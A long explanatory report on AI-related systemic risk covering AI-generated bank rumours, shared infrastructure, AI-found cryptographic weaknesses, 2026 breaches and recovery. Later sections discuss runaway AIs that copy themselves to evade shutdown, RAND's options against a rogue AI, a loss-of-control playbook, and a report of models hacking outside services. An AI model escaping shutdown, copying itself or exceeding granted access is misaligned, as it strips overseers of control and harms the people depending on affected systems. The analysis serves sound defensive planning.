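In the best-known study of AI rumours, two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, used AI in early 2025 to write false headlines and posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe. They then showed this material to 500 UK residents and polled them. Of these, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. About 80% said they were likely to share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

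The firms projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At an average balance of £8,267, this would move £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also passed the story on. Their headline estimate was that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

That estimate depends almost entirely on people doing what they say they would. Moving £1 million takes about 121 average accounts. At the study's rate of 405 withdrawals per 1,000 viewers, and ignoring sharing, about 300 people would need to see the advert. If only one viewer in 1,000 acted, the same £10 of advertising would move about £2,500. We can't tell from the poll which rate is closer to the truth, because answering a question takes little effort, while moving an account takes more and gives people time to look for a second source. One in 1,000 may be too low for a bank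 already in the news for its losses.

OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the study as a warning of a possible hazard, because the study describes no run caused by AI. A false rumour spread without AI has caused at least one small run. In May 2019, WhatsApp messages claimed that Metro Bank, a British lender, was about to fail, and customers queued at some London branches to empty their safe-deposit boxes. The rumour was believable because the bank had admitted an accounting error that January. The bank denied the rumour, raised new capital in May and survived.

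The study's advice is more useful than its estimate. It recommends that banks monitor social media and withdrawals together to notice when a particular story is making customers leave. A bank could then answer that story directly. *Bank Run, Interrupted* describes a way to test such answers by showing a panicky post to customers simulated by a language model and varying the bank's message. The simulation was checked against human responses, but simulated customers have no savings at risk and may not react as real customers would.

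### Deposit insurance and emergency lending

Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to run. *Understanding Bank Runs*, by Iyer and Puri, recounts that the United States raised its limit from $100,000 to $250,000 during the 2008 crisis. Britain covered £85,000 when the two firms ran their poll and has covered £120,000 since December 2025. The average balance in the study was about a tenth of the insured amount, so most of the people who said they would move their money had little to fear. Some may not have known about the insurance, or may have worried about a week without access to their account. Iyer and Puri studied a real run on an Indian bank and found that insurance was only partly effective there too. Insurance also does little for a company that keeps its payroll in one account.

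Central banks can lend a sound bank the cash to repay everyone who asks, taking the bank's investments as security. On 12 March 2023 the Federal Reserve set up a new programme offering loans of up to a year, and banks had borrowed about $74 billion from it by 19 April, according to GAO. The government also guaranteed every deposit at the two failed banks. The unusual withdrawals lasted only two business days and stopped on 14 March (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). The timing suggests that these measures worked, though we can't tell from it which mattered most.

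Emergency lending is not automatic. In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it had not arranged enough collateral in advance. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. A payment outage could also stop an emergency loan from reaching a bank.

Responding fast enough may become the main difficulty. The Federal Reserve had a weekend to design its programme in 2023. Danielsson argues that an AI managing a firm's cash is more likely to withdraw it from a bank if it expects official help to arrive too late, so slow help could make crises more frequent as well as worse. Central banks could have banks pledge their investments and rehearse the loan in advance, so that the money can go out within minutes. Someone would still have to judge quickly whether the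 bank was sound, and a convincing forgery could make that harder.

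## Shared suppliers, time signals and cryptography

A central bank can lend to a struggling bank only if both can still send payments. Even if their computers aren't connected to each other, they could fail on the same day if both banks rent servers from the same cloud company or run the same security program. Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy from many of the same suppliers, use the same satellites and rely on the same encryption. An attacker trying to harm several networks at once may therefore do better to attack something they share.

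### How a shared supplier changes the odds

Suppose a military supply network and a payment network are each down on 1% of days. If their outages are independent, both will be down on 0.01% of days, or about one day in 27 years. Now suppose that half of each network's outages come from a supplier they both use. That supplier fails on 0.5% of days and stops both networks every time. The other outages rarely coincide, so both networks are down on about 0.5% of days, fifty times as often as if their outages were independent.

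| Share of each network's outages caused by the shared supplier | Days with both networks out | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | One day in 27 years |
| 1% | 0.02% | One day in 14 years |
| 10% | 0.11% | One day in two and a half years |
| 50% | 0.50% | Nearly two days a year |
| All | 1% | Nearly four days a year |

Each network is out on 1% of days in every row, so neither operator would notice the danger from its own records. A third network used as a backup would hardly help if it had the same supplier. All three would be down together on about 0.5% of days, compared with one day in a million if they were independent. These figures are invented and apply only to accidental outages. An attacker who knew about the shared supplier would attack it, probably on a day when the damage would be greatest.

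### Software, cloud and telephone failures

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a faulty file meant to help its software recognise attacks. The file called for 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20, and it crashed when it tried to read the missing one from the wrong part of the computer's memory. Because the software ran in the innermost layer of Windows, it crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed, less than 1% of those running Windows, but they included computers at banks, airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The accident involved no AI, but an intruder in control of the same update system could have done at least as much damage.

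The NotPetya malware of June 2017 was an attack, also carried out without AI. Hackers whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence officers hid it in updates to M.E.Doc, a program many companies in Ukraine used for tax returns. From there it spread through corporate networks around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could restore the data it had scrambled, even by paying. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. NotPetya wiped nearly all of the roughly 150 servers that controlled access to Maersk's network and held copies of one another's data. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected that office before the attack. The copies protected Maersk against the failure of a single server, but the servers all ran the same software on the same network, so the same malware could wipe them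 together.

Telephone and cloud companies can cause similar failures. In July 2022 a mistake during an upgrade cut off more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company. Canada's debit card network relied on Rogers and failed across the country. Some Rogers engineers couldn't reach one another because their phones also used the Rogers network. In October 2025 a software fault in one group of Amazon data centres disrupted several British banks, the payment app Venmo and the messaging app Signal on the same day. A bank clerk could have lost both the payment system and the app she would have used for a check through a separate channel.

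### Satellites used as clocks

GPS satellites carry atomic clocks, and a cheap receiver can use their signals to tell the time to well within a millionth of a second. Mobile phone companies use this timing to stop neighbouring masts from interfering with each other. Stock exchanges use it to put trades in order, and some military radios use it to change frequency together. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them.

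On 26 January 2016, while the US Air Force was retiring an old satellite, a software error caused about half of the GPS satellites to broadcast a time correction that was wrong by 13.7 millionths of a second. Navigation was unaffected, but telecoms companies received alarms for about 12 hours and the BBC's digital radio had trouble.

A network can use its own clock when GPS fails, but how long this works depends on the clock's accuracy. Some mobile networks need their masts' clocks to stay within 1.5 millionths of a second of the correct time. A clock that gains or loses one part in 10 billion drifts by 8.6 millionths of a second a day, so it would pass that limit in about four hours. A small atomic clock accurate to one part in 100 billion would last nearly two days, and one a hundred times more accurate would last almost six months.

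A false time can be more dangerous than no time, because the receiver may not raise an alarm. If an intruder set a military unit's clock back by a day, yesterday's order could look new unless the unit also checked the order's serial number. An AI without a radio transmitter could not imitate a GPS signal itself, so it would have to alter the time on a server inside the network or take over someone else's transmitter.

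### Satellites that serve civilians and nuclear forces

GPS satellites also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions and report them to the US government. An enemy that disabled the satellites to misdirect conventional bombs would also destroy part of this detection system, and US leaders might think that was the real aim. An attack on satellites that carry both nuclear orders and ordinary military messages could cause the same misunderstanding.

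Civilians and armies share commercial satellites. Hours before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. Ukraine's military was among the customers, but the attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The hackers, whom Western governments linked to Russia, are not known to have used AI. They sent harmful commands to the modems from the network's management system on the ground, without having to tamper with the satellite itself.

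The United States is buying separate satellites to carry nuclear orders, and in 2025 gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for the first of them. Apart from the cost, one drawback is that an enemy may be more willing to attack an ordinary military satellite once it knows the satellite has no nuclear role.

### What encryption and signatures guarantee

Encryption keeps a message secret from anyone without the key. Digital signatures show whose key signed a payment message, software update or military order, and reveal any later change.

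Most networks use two kinds of encryption together. A fast cipher, usually AES, scrambles the message with a secret key that both sides share. If they don't yet have a shared key, they first use public-key cryptography to agree on one over an open line. Digital signatures also use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest methods, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers someone multiplied together.

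In a toy version, a commander publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Her computer reduces an order to a short number, here 4. It raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The receiving unit raises 16 to the power of 3, divides the result, 4,096, by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. That matches the order's number, so the unit accepts the order. If an intruder changed the order so that it reduced to 5, the check would fail.

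This example is easy to break because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Anyone who knows the factors can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and look for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, the commander's secret. Real RSA uses numbers of more than 600 digits, which no known method can factor in a practical time on today's computers.

A mathematical shortcut would therefore let an intruder forge signatures without stealing a key. Cancelling a captured headquarters' key would be useless, because the intruder could calculate its replacement too. A forged payment message could pass as a real bank's, and a thief could empty some cryptocurrency accounts. An intruder could also forge a software update that would pass every customer's check, without breaking into the software's maker as the SolarWinds hackers had to. Launch crews who compare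 a code with one in a sealed envelope would be less exposed, because that comparison does not depend on a hard calculation.

Broken encryption exposes old messages as well as new ones, because a spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and read it once it finds a way. To judge the risk, the cryptographer Michele Mosca adds the time a secret must be kept to the time needed to change the encryption. If an informant's name must stay secret for 25 years and the agency protecting it needs four years to change its encryption, the name is safe only if a workable attack is at least 29 years away. Digital signatures are easier to protect in this respect, since a forgery is useful only while someone still accepts the old method.

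### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other improved on earlier attacks against a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither affected systems in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that outsiders can easily check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A small speed-up to an attack that would still take far too long is harder to check, and experts must confirm that even a computer-checked proof proves the right statement.

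On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the grids of points on which some of the newest encryption standards are based. One described a faster attack using a quantum computer, which could solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary computer. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, no existing quantum computer could run the attack, and the other three papers supported the security of lattices. Rumours that AI had broken RSA were false.

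Two days later, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new algorithms, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Many readers confused this warning with the lattice papers. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the discovery was separate, new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The British prime minister's office said the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's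 *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Software fixes cannot remove such flaws, so users have to replace the algorithms. The companies are moving their own systems to new algorithms by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

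They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Whitehouse would not say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. However, these methods were never approved for the networks concerned, and the agency did not say that anyone had broken them. It also suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, so it probably did not think an enemy could soon break them. Outsiders therefore can't work out which algorithms are weak or how difficult an attack would be.

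Secrecy gives defenders time, but perhaps not much. Rivals now know there is something to find, and the companies expect others to make similar discoveries. In mid-2026, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Nobody has publicly measured the gap in this kind of mathematics, but if it is similar, the companies' target of mid-2027 looks sensible and government deadlines of 2030 look late.

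### Moving to post-quantum algorithms

The replacements run on ordinary computers and are known as post-quantum cryptography, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) defines as algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the American standards institute, published the first three standards in August 2024. Two rely on the difficulty of finding a hidden point in a lattice, a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The third, a signature method, relies only on the scrambling functions computers already use to reduce a message to a short number.

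NIST (2026) remains confident in these standards, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. An executive order from June 2026 requires the most important American government systems to use post-quantum methods for key agreement by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, with everything else to follow by 2035. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. The NCSC has not changed that date, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional". About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption.

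Governments set these dates mainly because of quantum computers, which take years to build. A mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers could be used as soon as someone discovers it. The British timetable therefore depends on Whitehouse being right that only states could use the discovery.

Moving to post-quantum cryptography is slow because an organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old methods. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's six steps begin with such an inventory. The new methods also use more data. A common lattice signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical signature today, which hardly matters on an office network but may matter on a slow radio link. Some devices can't switch to the new methods at all. DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*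 (2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later.

If everyone moves to lattice-based cryptography, they will again depend on one kind of mathematics. Anthropic said its November papers had lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that the standards use. NIST has chosen a backup method for agreeing on keys, based on error-correcting codes. Some systems already combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to swap algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) makes it part of the move to quantum-resistant encryption. This flexibility adds a risk, because an intruder may be able to switch a system back to a weak algorithm it still accepts.

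The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at this work at about the best possible time, because standards bodies are still choosing new algorithms. This is reassuring about methods still under review, but it doesn't protect messages that spies have already recorded.

### The breaches of October and November 2026

Hackers hit hundreds of organisations in October 2026, which security experts called "Black October". According to Ma, the victims included Sony, the State Bank of India and the US Federal Election Commission. Attacks also warmed freezers in Europe and at American military bases enough to spoil the food. In November the victims included FIFA and several US agencies.

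| Incident | Known cause | Known part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 companies, including Deere and Cummins | One hacker's campaign against more than 1,200 websites | AI agents carried out the break-ins |
| Attacks on websites that use PHP | Two flaws about ten years old | AI helped researchers find the flaws |
| Binance | A North Korean group, according to the FBI | Thieves used an internal AI tool during the break-in |
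| Expedia | Entry through an outside data provider | None reported |
| Cloud One | A software vulnerability, according to a Reuters source | Unknown |
| Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | Unexplained, and perhaps not an attack | Unknown |

No public finding connects these incidents to a single culprit or flaw. The clearest evidence of AI involvement comes from the campaign in the first row. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the hacker started the agents on 25 September and left them to work without further help. The agents used about $5,000 worth of DeepSeek and Claude Code, or roughly $4 per target and $50 per successful break-in. They broke into about one target in twelve, a poor rate for an attacker interested in one particular company but good enough for one who will take any of them.

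PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, is a shared dependency. As of 21 October, CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, had not seen anyone exploit the two flaws. On 26 October it listed them as under attack and gave federal agencies three days to fix them, according to Lake (2026) in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. Lake adds that some of the month's other incidents came from human error.

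It is also unclear how much the number of attacks rose. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) summarises a Reuters survey of 16 security companies. Sygnia saw three times as many attacks as a year earlier, Kroll 72% more and Rapid7 41% more, but Sophos and Huntress saw no overall increase. Rapid7's count of severe breaches stayed level. The companies serve different customers and did not all measure the same thing, and businesses that read about a wave of attacks may call for help sooner. The survey is decent evidence that attacks increased, especially minor ones. It can't show how many involved AI because, as Aldasoro and colleagues note about breach statistics generally, attackers do not report which tools they used.

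### What the remedies cost

Using different suppliers makes it less likely that all of them fail at once, but more likely that at least one does. If each of two independent suppliers fails on 1% of days, at least one is down on about 2% of days. The organisation also pays for two contracts and needs staff who understand both systems. A second supplier can make secret data easier to steal, because a thief needs to break into only one of the two. The suppliers may also share a cloud company or a telephone line without telling their customers, so a buyer has to ask what each one depends on.

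No single bank has much power to make a large cloud company answer that question, but regulators do. In November 2025 European authorities named 19 technology providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the financial system, which lets supervisors inspect them and demand changes. The providers will probably pass the cost on to customers. Small competitors may struggle to meet the rules, which could leave banks with fewer suppliers. Aldasoro and colleagues want stronger oversight of this kind, as well as joint searches for flaws in the code that banks share.

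As a backup, a small atomic clock costs a few thousand dollars, and a more accurate caesium clock costs tens of thousands. At $3,000 each, clocks for 10,000 phone masts would cost $30 million. A company can spend less by putting a few very accurate clocks at central sites and sending the time out by cable, but all its masts then depend on those sites and cables.

Patching faster closes flaws before more attackers learn to use them. Many organisations have put off spending on the money and staff this requires, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can now find. Patching faster also leaves less time to catch a faulty update before it spreads. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines that failed, and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If the update were an urgent fix, however,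 that hour would leave the other 99% exposed, and an attacker with AI may need no longer. An organisation could shorten the wait for machines that face the internet and keep it for those that run a hospital ward or settle payments, if it knows which machines are which.

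## Disconnecting, stopping a runaway AI and restoring service

An organisation that knows which of its machines matter most can decide in advance which ones to disconnect in an attack. When an intruder gets in, staff have to notice, find someone with the authority to disconnect the affected machines, disconnect them, and keep essential work going by hand. Later they restore the data from copies they know are clean and reconnect the machines.

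### Who may pull the plug

The main cost of detecting intruders is staff wages, and much of that money goes on checking false alarms. An organisation that cuts this spending may pay more later, because the longer an intruder goes unnoticed, the older the last clean backup will be.

The decision to disconnect can be quick if someone on shift has the authority to make it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, found a ransom note on a computer. A control-room supervisor was authorised to stop the pipeline, and by about 6:10 all 5,500 miles had shut down. Criminals had broken into the office network, and AI played no known part. The company later found no sign that they had reached the pumps, but nobody could be sure of that at the time. The pipeline stayed shut for five days, thousands of petrol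 stations ran dry, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

Officials often hesitate to disconnect a system because the cost is certain and visible, while the attack it would prevent might never have happened. Suppose closing a payment system for a day costs £5 million, and leaving a real intruder inside would cost £200 million. If closing the system prevents the whole loss, it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real intruder exceeds 2.5%. But if an official closed the system each time that chance was just above 2.5%, about 39 of every 40 closures would be unnecessary, and the official would probably be dismissed after far fewer than 40.

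There are better reasons to wait. An intruder who sees machines going offline may wipe the rest, and investigators may want to find every way in before they close any of them. Waiting makes sense while the intruder is only copying documents, but much less sense if the intruder can release payments or change orders. A military headquarters that disconnects during a battle may also help the enemy, who could fake the signs of a break-in to make it disconnect.

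Stock exchanges set the rules for trading halts in advance, which avoids arguments over when to stop trading. Other organisations could also set rules for disconnecting, for example by letting any duty officer isolate an office network for an hour but requiring a commander's approval for anything longer.

Isolation is less disruptive on a network already divided into zones, because staff can close one zone and leave the others running. They also need a way to close it that the intruder doesn't control. If the intruder has taken over the control plane, the screen may show a server as offline when it is still running. Pulling out a cable solves this, but customers who rent servers from a cloud company can't do this themselves, so they need a phone number that someone at the company will answer at night.

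### Working by hand

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and AI played no known part in it. The hackers had got into the office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and collected the passwords engineers used to log in to the control systems remotely. On the afternoon of the attack, they opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. At one company, operators watched the cursor move across the screen and could not stop it.

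The hackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, and they flooded a call centre with calls so that customers had trouble reporting the outage. They damaged the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely.

Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and all customers had power again within about six hours. But some control centres were still not fully working two months later, and crews had to keep operating breakers by hand. The companies were fortunate that the breakers had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A newer grid with fewer field crews might have taken longer to recover. Dubber and Lazar want governments to pay for non-digital backups of this kind.

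An AI with no body could not have held those breakers open, but it might have misled the crews. Closing a breaker onto a line under repair could kill the people working on it, so crews need a radio or telephone that doesn't depend on the compromised network.

Armed forces practise working without their networks more than most companies do. American units write a communications plan with a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency method, so soldiers know what to try next without asking. The last method may be a messenger. At the Army's National Training Center in California, a resident force playing the enemy jams visiting units' radios and GPS. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. Commanders also explain the purpose of an order, so a unit that loses contact can still act sensibly.

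A platoon can hold a bridge this way for days. Air defence and fuel supply suffer more, because they depend on data from many places at once. If two of the four methods use the same satellite, losing it could disable both. A unit that acts on its own judgement may also keep fighting after a ceasefire it has not heard about.

Civilian services face similar limits. In most countries, cash is the only general way to pay offline, and a hospital that goes back to paper can treat fewer patients. Practice also costs money, because an organisation has to slow its normal work for a day to check that it still has the paper forms it needs.

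### Copies known to be clean

When a database disappears, staff notice at once and load last night's copy. After an integrity attack, they first have to find out when the changes began, then separate the false entries from the genuine ones made since.

If an intruder alters an army depot's stock records for 60 days before anyone notices, an archive that goes back only 30 days holds no clean copy.

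| What happened | Copies kept | Newest clean copy | Changes to re-enter | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records wiped | Daily for 30 days | 1 day old | 500 | Half a day |
| Records altered for 20 days | Daily for 30 days | 21 days old | 10,500 | 11 days |
| Records altered for 60 days | Daily for 30 days | None | Unknown | As long as a full stock count |
| Records altered for 60 days | Daily for 30 days, monthly for a year | About 75 days old | 37,500 | 38 days |
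| Records altered for 60 days | Daily for 90 days | 61 days old | 30,500 | 31 days |

Keeping monthly copies as well means storing 42 copies, compared with 90 for the last option, but recovery takes about a week longer. Without a clean copy, a depot can count its stock, but an intelligence agency would have to go back to whoever supplied its reports.

To find out when the alterations began, staff can check the middle copy against paper records from the same day, then check the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeat until they find the first altered copy. With 90 daily copies this takes at most seven checks. But the method only works if each check detects any false entries in the copy, and a small sample would often miss them if an intruder had altered one record in a thousand.

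A backup can contain accurate data and still be dangerous, because an intruder may have been in the system for months before altering anything. Restoring the whole machine could also restore the intruder's way in. It is safer to reinstall the programs from the maker's originals and take only the data from the backup.

Before reconnecting, staff should replace the passwords and signing keys that the intruder could have copied. They can then reconnect one part of the network at a time, starting with the most urgent service, and watch for attempts to contact unfamiliar servers. These steps can add days to an outage when customers are already angry. Settlement systems have little time for them because they aim to restart within two hours. Other organisations may also refuse to reconnect until they have seen evidence that the network is clean.

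### An AI that has copied itself

A runaway AI, meaning one that keeps operating after people try to stop it, is harder to shut down if it has copied itself to other people's computers. Removing it from one network leaves the copies elsewhere running, and no official has authority over all the machines.

An AI company has much more control over its own computers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July, and that some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Such a pause would not affect a copy of a model running on a stolen server in another country.

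Deleting every copy of a runaway AI becomes much harder as the number of copies grows. If responders have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, their chance of getting all of them is about 82% for 20 copies (0.99 to the power of 20) and about 0.004% for 1,000. On average, ten of the 1,000 would survive and could start again. This calculation assumes that each search is independent, but copies that hide in the same way would probably be found or missed together.

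The hardware that a leading model needs makes the smaller number more plausible. A less capable model that runs on ordinary computers could hide in many more places.

### RAND's three options

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

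The most destructive way to stop a runaway AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates a sudden voltage in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimetre long, enough to ruin small components. Each pulse would be near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

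Vermeer doubts that electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would stop a runaway AI. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar shielding. Nobody can find out how much equipment would fail without trying it. The pulses could also wreck power grids and telephone networks that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

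The second option is to shut down the internet, which would stop copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. It would also disrupt banking, emergency services, industrial plants and armed forces. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
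- **Disabling the address book.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be the easier target. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. The AI could also use numerical addresses directly.
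- **Cutting physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, however, as well as satellites and private cables.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

The third option is to use other software against the runaway AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the runaway and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are still speculative. A hunter could run on whole data centres, while the runaway would have to steal its computing power. But a hunter under tight human control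 might be too slow to stop the runaway, and one with more autonomy might itself become a runaway. The AI might also find and use the vermin's off switch.

Vermeer suggests using the hunter first, then a shutdown, and nuclear explosions only as a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would also cut the hunter off from machines it had not yet reached.

Vermeer's doubts about all three seem justified, but they apply to a scenario he deliberately made very hard. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and assumes that the AI can survive without people to maintain its hardware, which present systems can't do. He says that local action would probably be better where responders can identify the targets, and that governments should arrange it with one another before a crisis.

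### Limits set beforehand

Vermeer concludes that prevention is essential. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues give practical advice on it in a November 2025 playbook from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They distinguish three levels of severity by how much harm an AI does and how hard it is to stop.

The mildest degree of loss of control is called "deviation". For example, an AI agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest price. "Bounded loss of control" does serious damage, but people can eventually contain it. In one such scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios in the literature that were specific enough to plot, eight were bounded and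 four were strict. On this scale, the break-ins of July 2026 were probably deviations.

The three categories help officials avoid treating every misbehaving agent as a catastrophe. They fit a self-copying AI less well, because persistence and severity mostly rise together from one category to the next, and such an AI could survive for years on neglected servers without doing much harm.

The playbook's advice applies even when officials don't know exactly how capable an AI is. Stix and colleagues tell officials to consider first where they plan to use it and whether one failure could spread to other systems. They would rule out some uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. Next, officials should check what the AI can reach, such as the internet or an email account, and remove any access the task doesn't require. Finally, they should limit what the AI may do with the access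 that remains.

An agent that forecasts the depot's fuel needs, for instance, needs to read the stock records but not change them. It also has no reason to open accounts with cloud companies, and without that ability it would find it harder to rent computers for copies of itself. Removing these permissions does almost no harm, whereas any of Vermeer's options could cripple whole countries.

Stix and colleagues expect such limits to weaken over time, because an agent that can do more is worth more to its owner. A future AI might also persuade people to give it more access, or get around the limits itself. Stix and colleagues argue that society will almost certainly face a loss of control eventually, since even an AI with the right goals can malfunction. This argument is theoretical, includes no probabilities or dates, and is less convincing than the practical advice. Their call for emergency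 plans that are easy to carry out makes sense whether or not the argument is right.

### Warning another government

An attack by a runaway AI could easily look like an attack by a foreign state. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack. They did not learn until about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker proved essential to deciding how to respond to other countries. In a real crisis, a government could retaliate against the wrong country within days.

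The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It has always carried text rather than speech, which gives translators time to work and leaders time to think, and leaves no voice for an AI to imitate.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely, except that the American one uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent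 said in November that the wider talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such details can matter. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed AI hotline with China is modeled on the Washington-Moscow line, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Such a line would need staff at both ends day and night.

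A crisis may also involve more than two countries. No hotline links several nuclear-armed states at once, and some pairs have no direct line at all, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. CATALINK is the institute's design for a shared system. Leaders would type messages on a simple device called the Puck, and a second component, the Broker, would route each one. If ordinary networks failed, messages could travel over a dedicated network of radio and other links. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes the aim as "radical simplicity", with as few parts as possible so there is less to break or attack.

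Each country would build its own CATALINK devices from a public design, so none would have to trust another's hardware. The Swiss and German governments support the project, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) says it would need the backing of most, and ideally all, nuclear-armed states. CATALINK also needs connections to some national systems, and these could give an intruder a way in.

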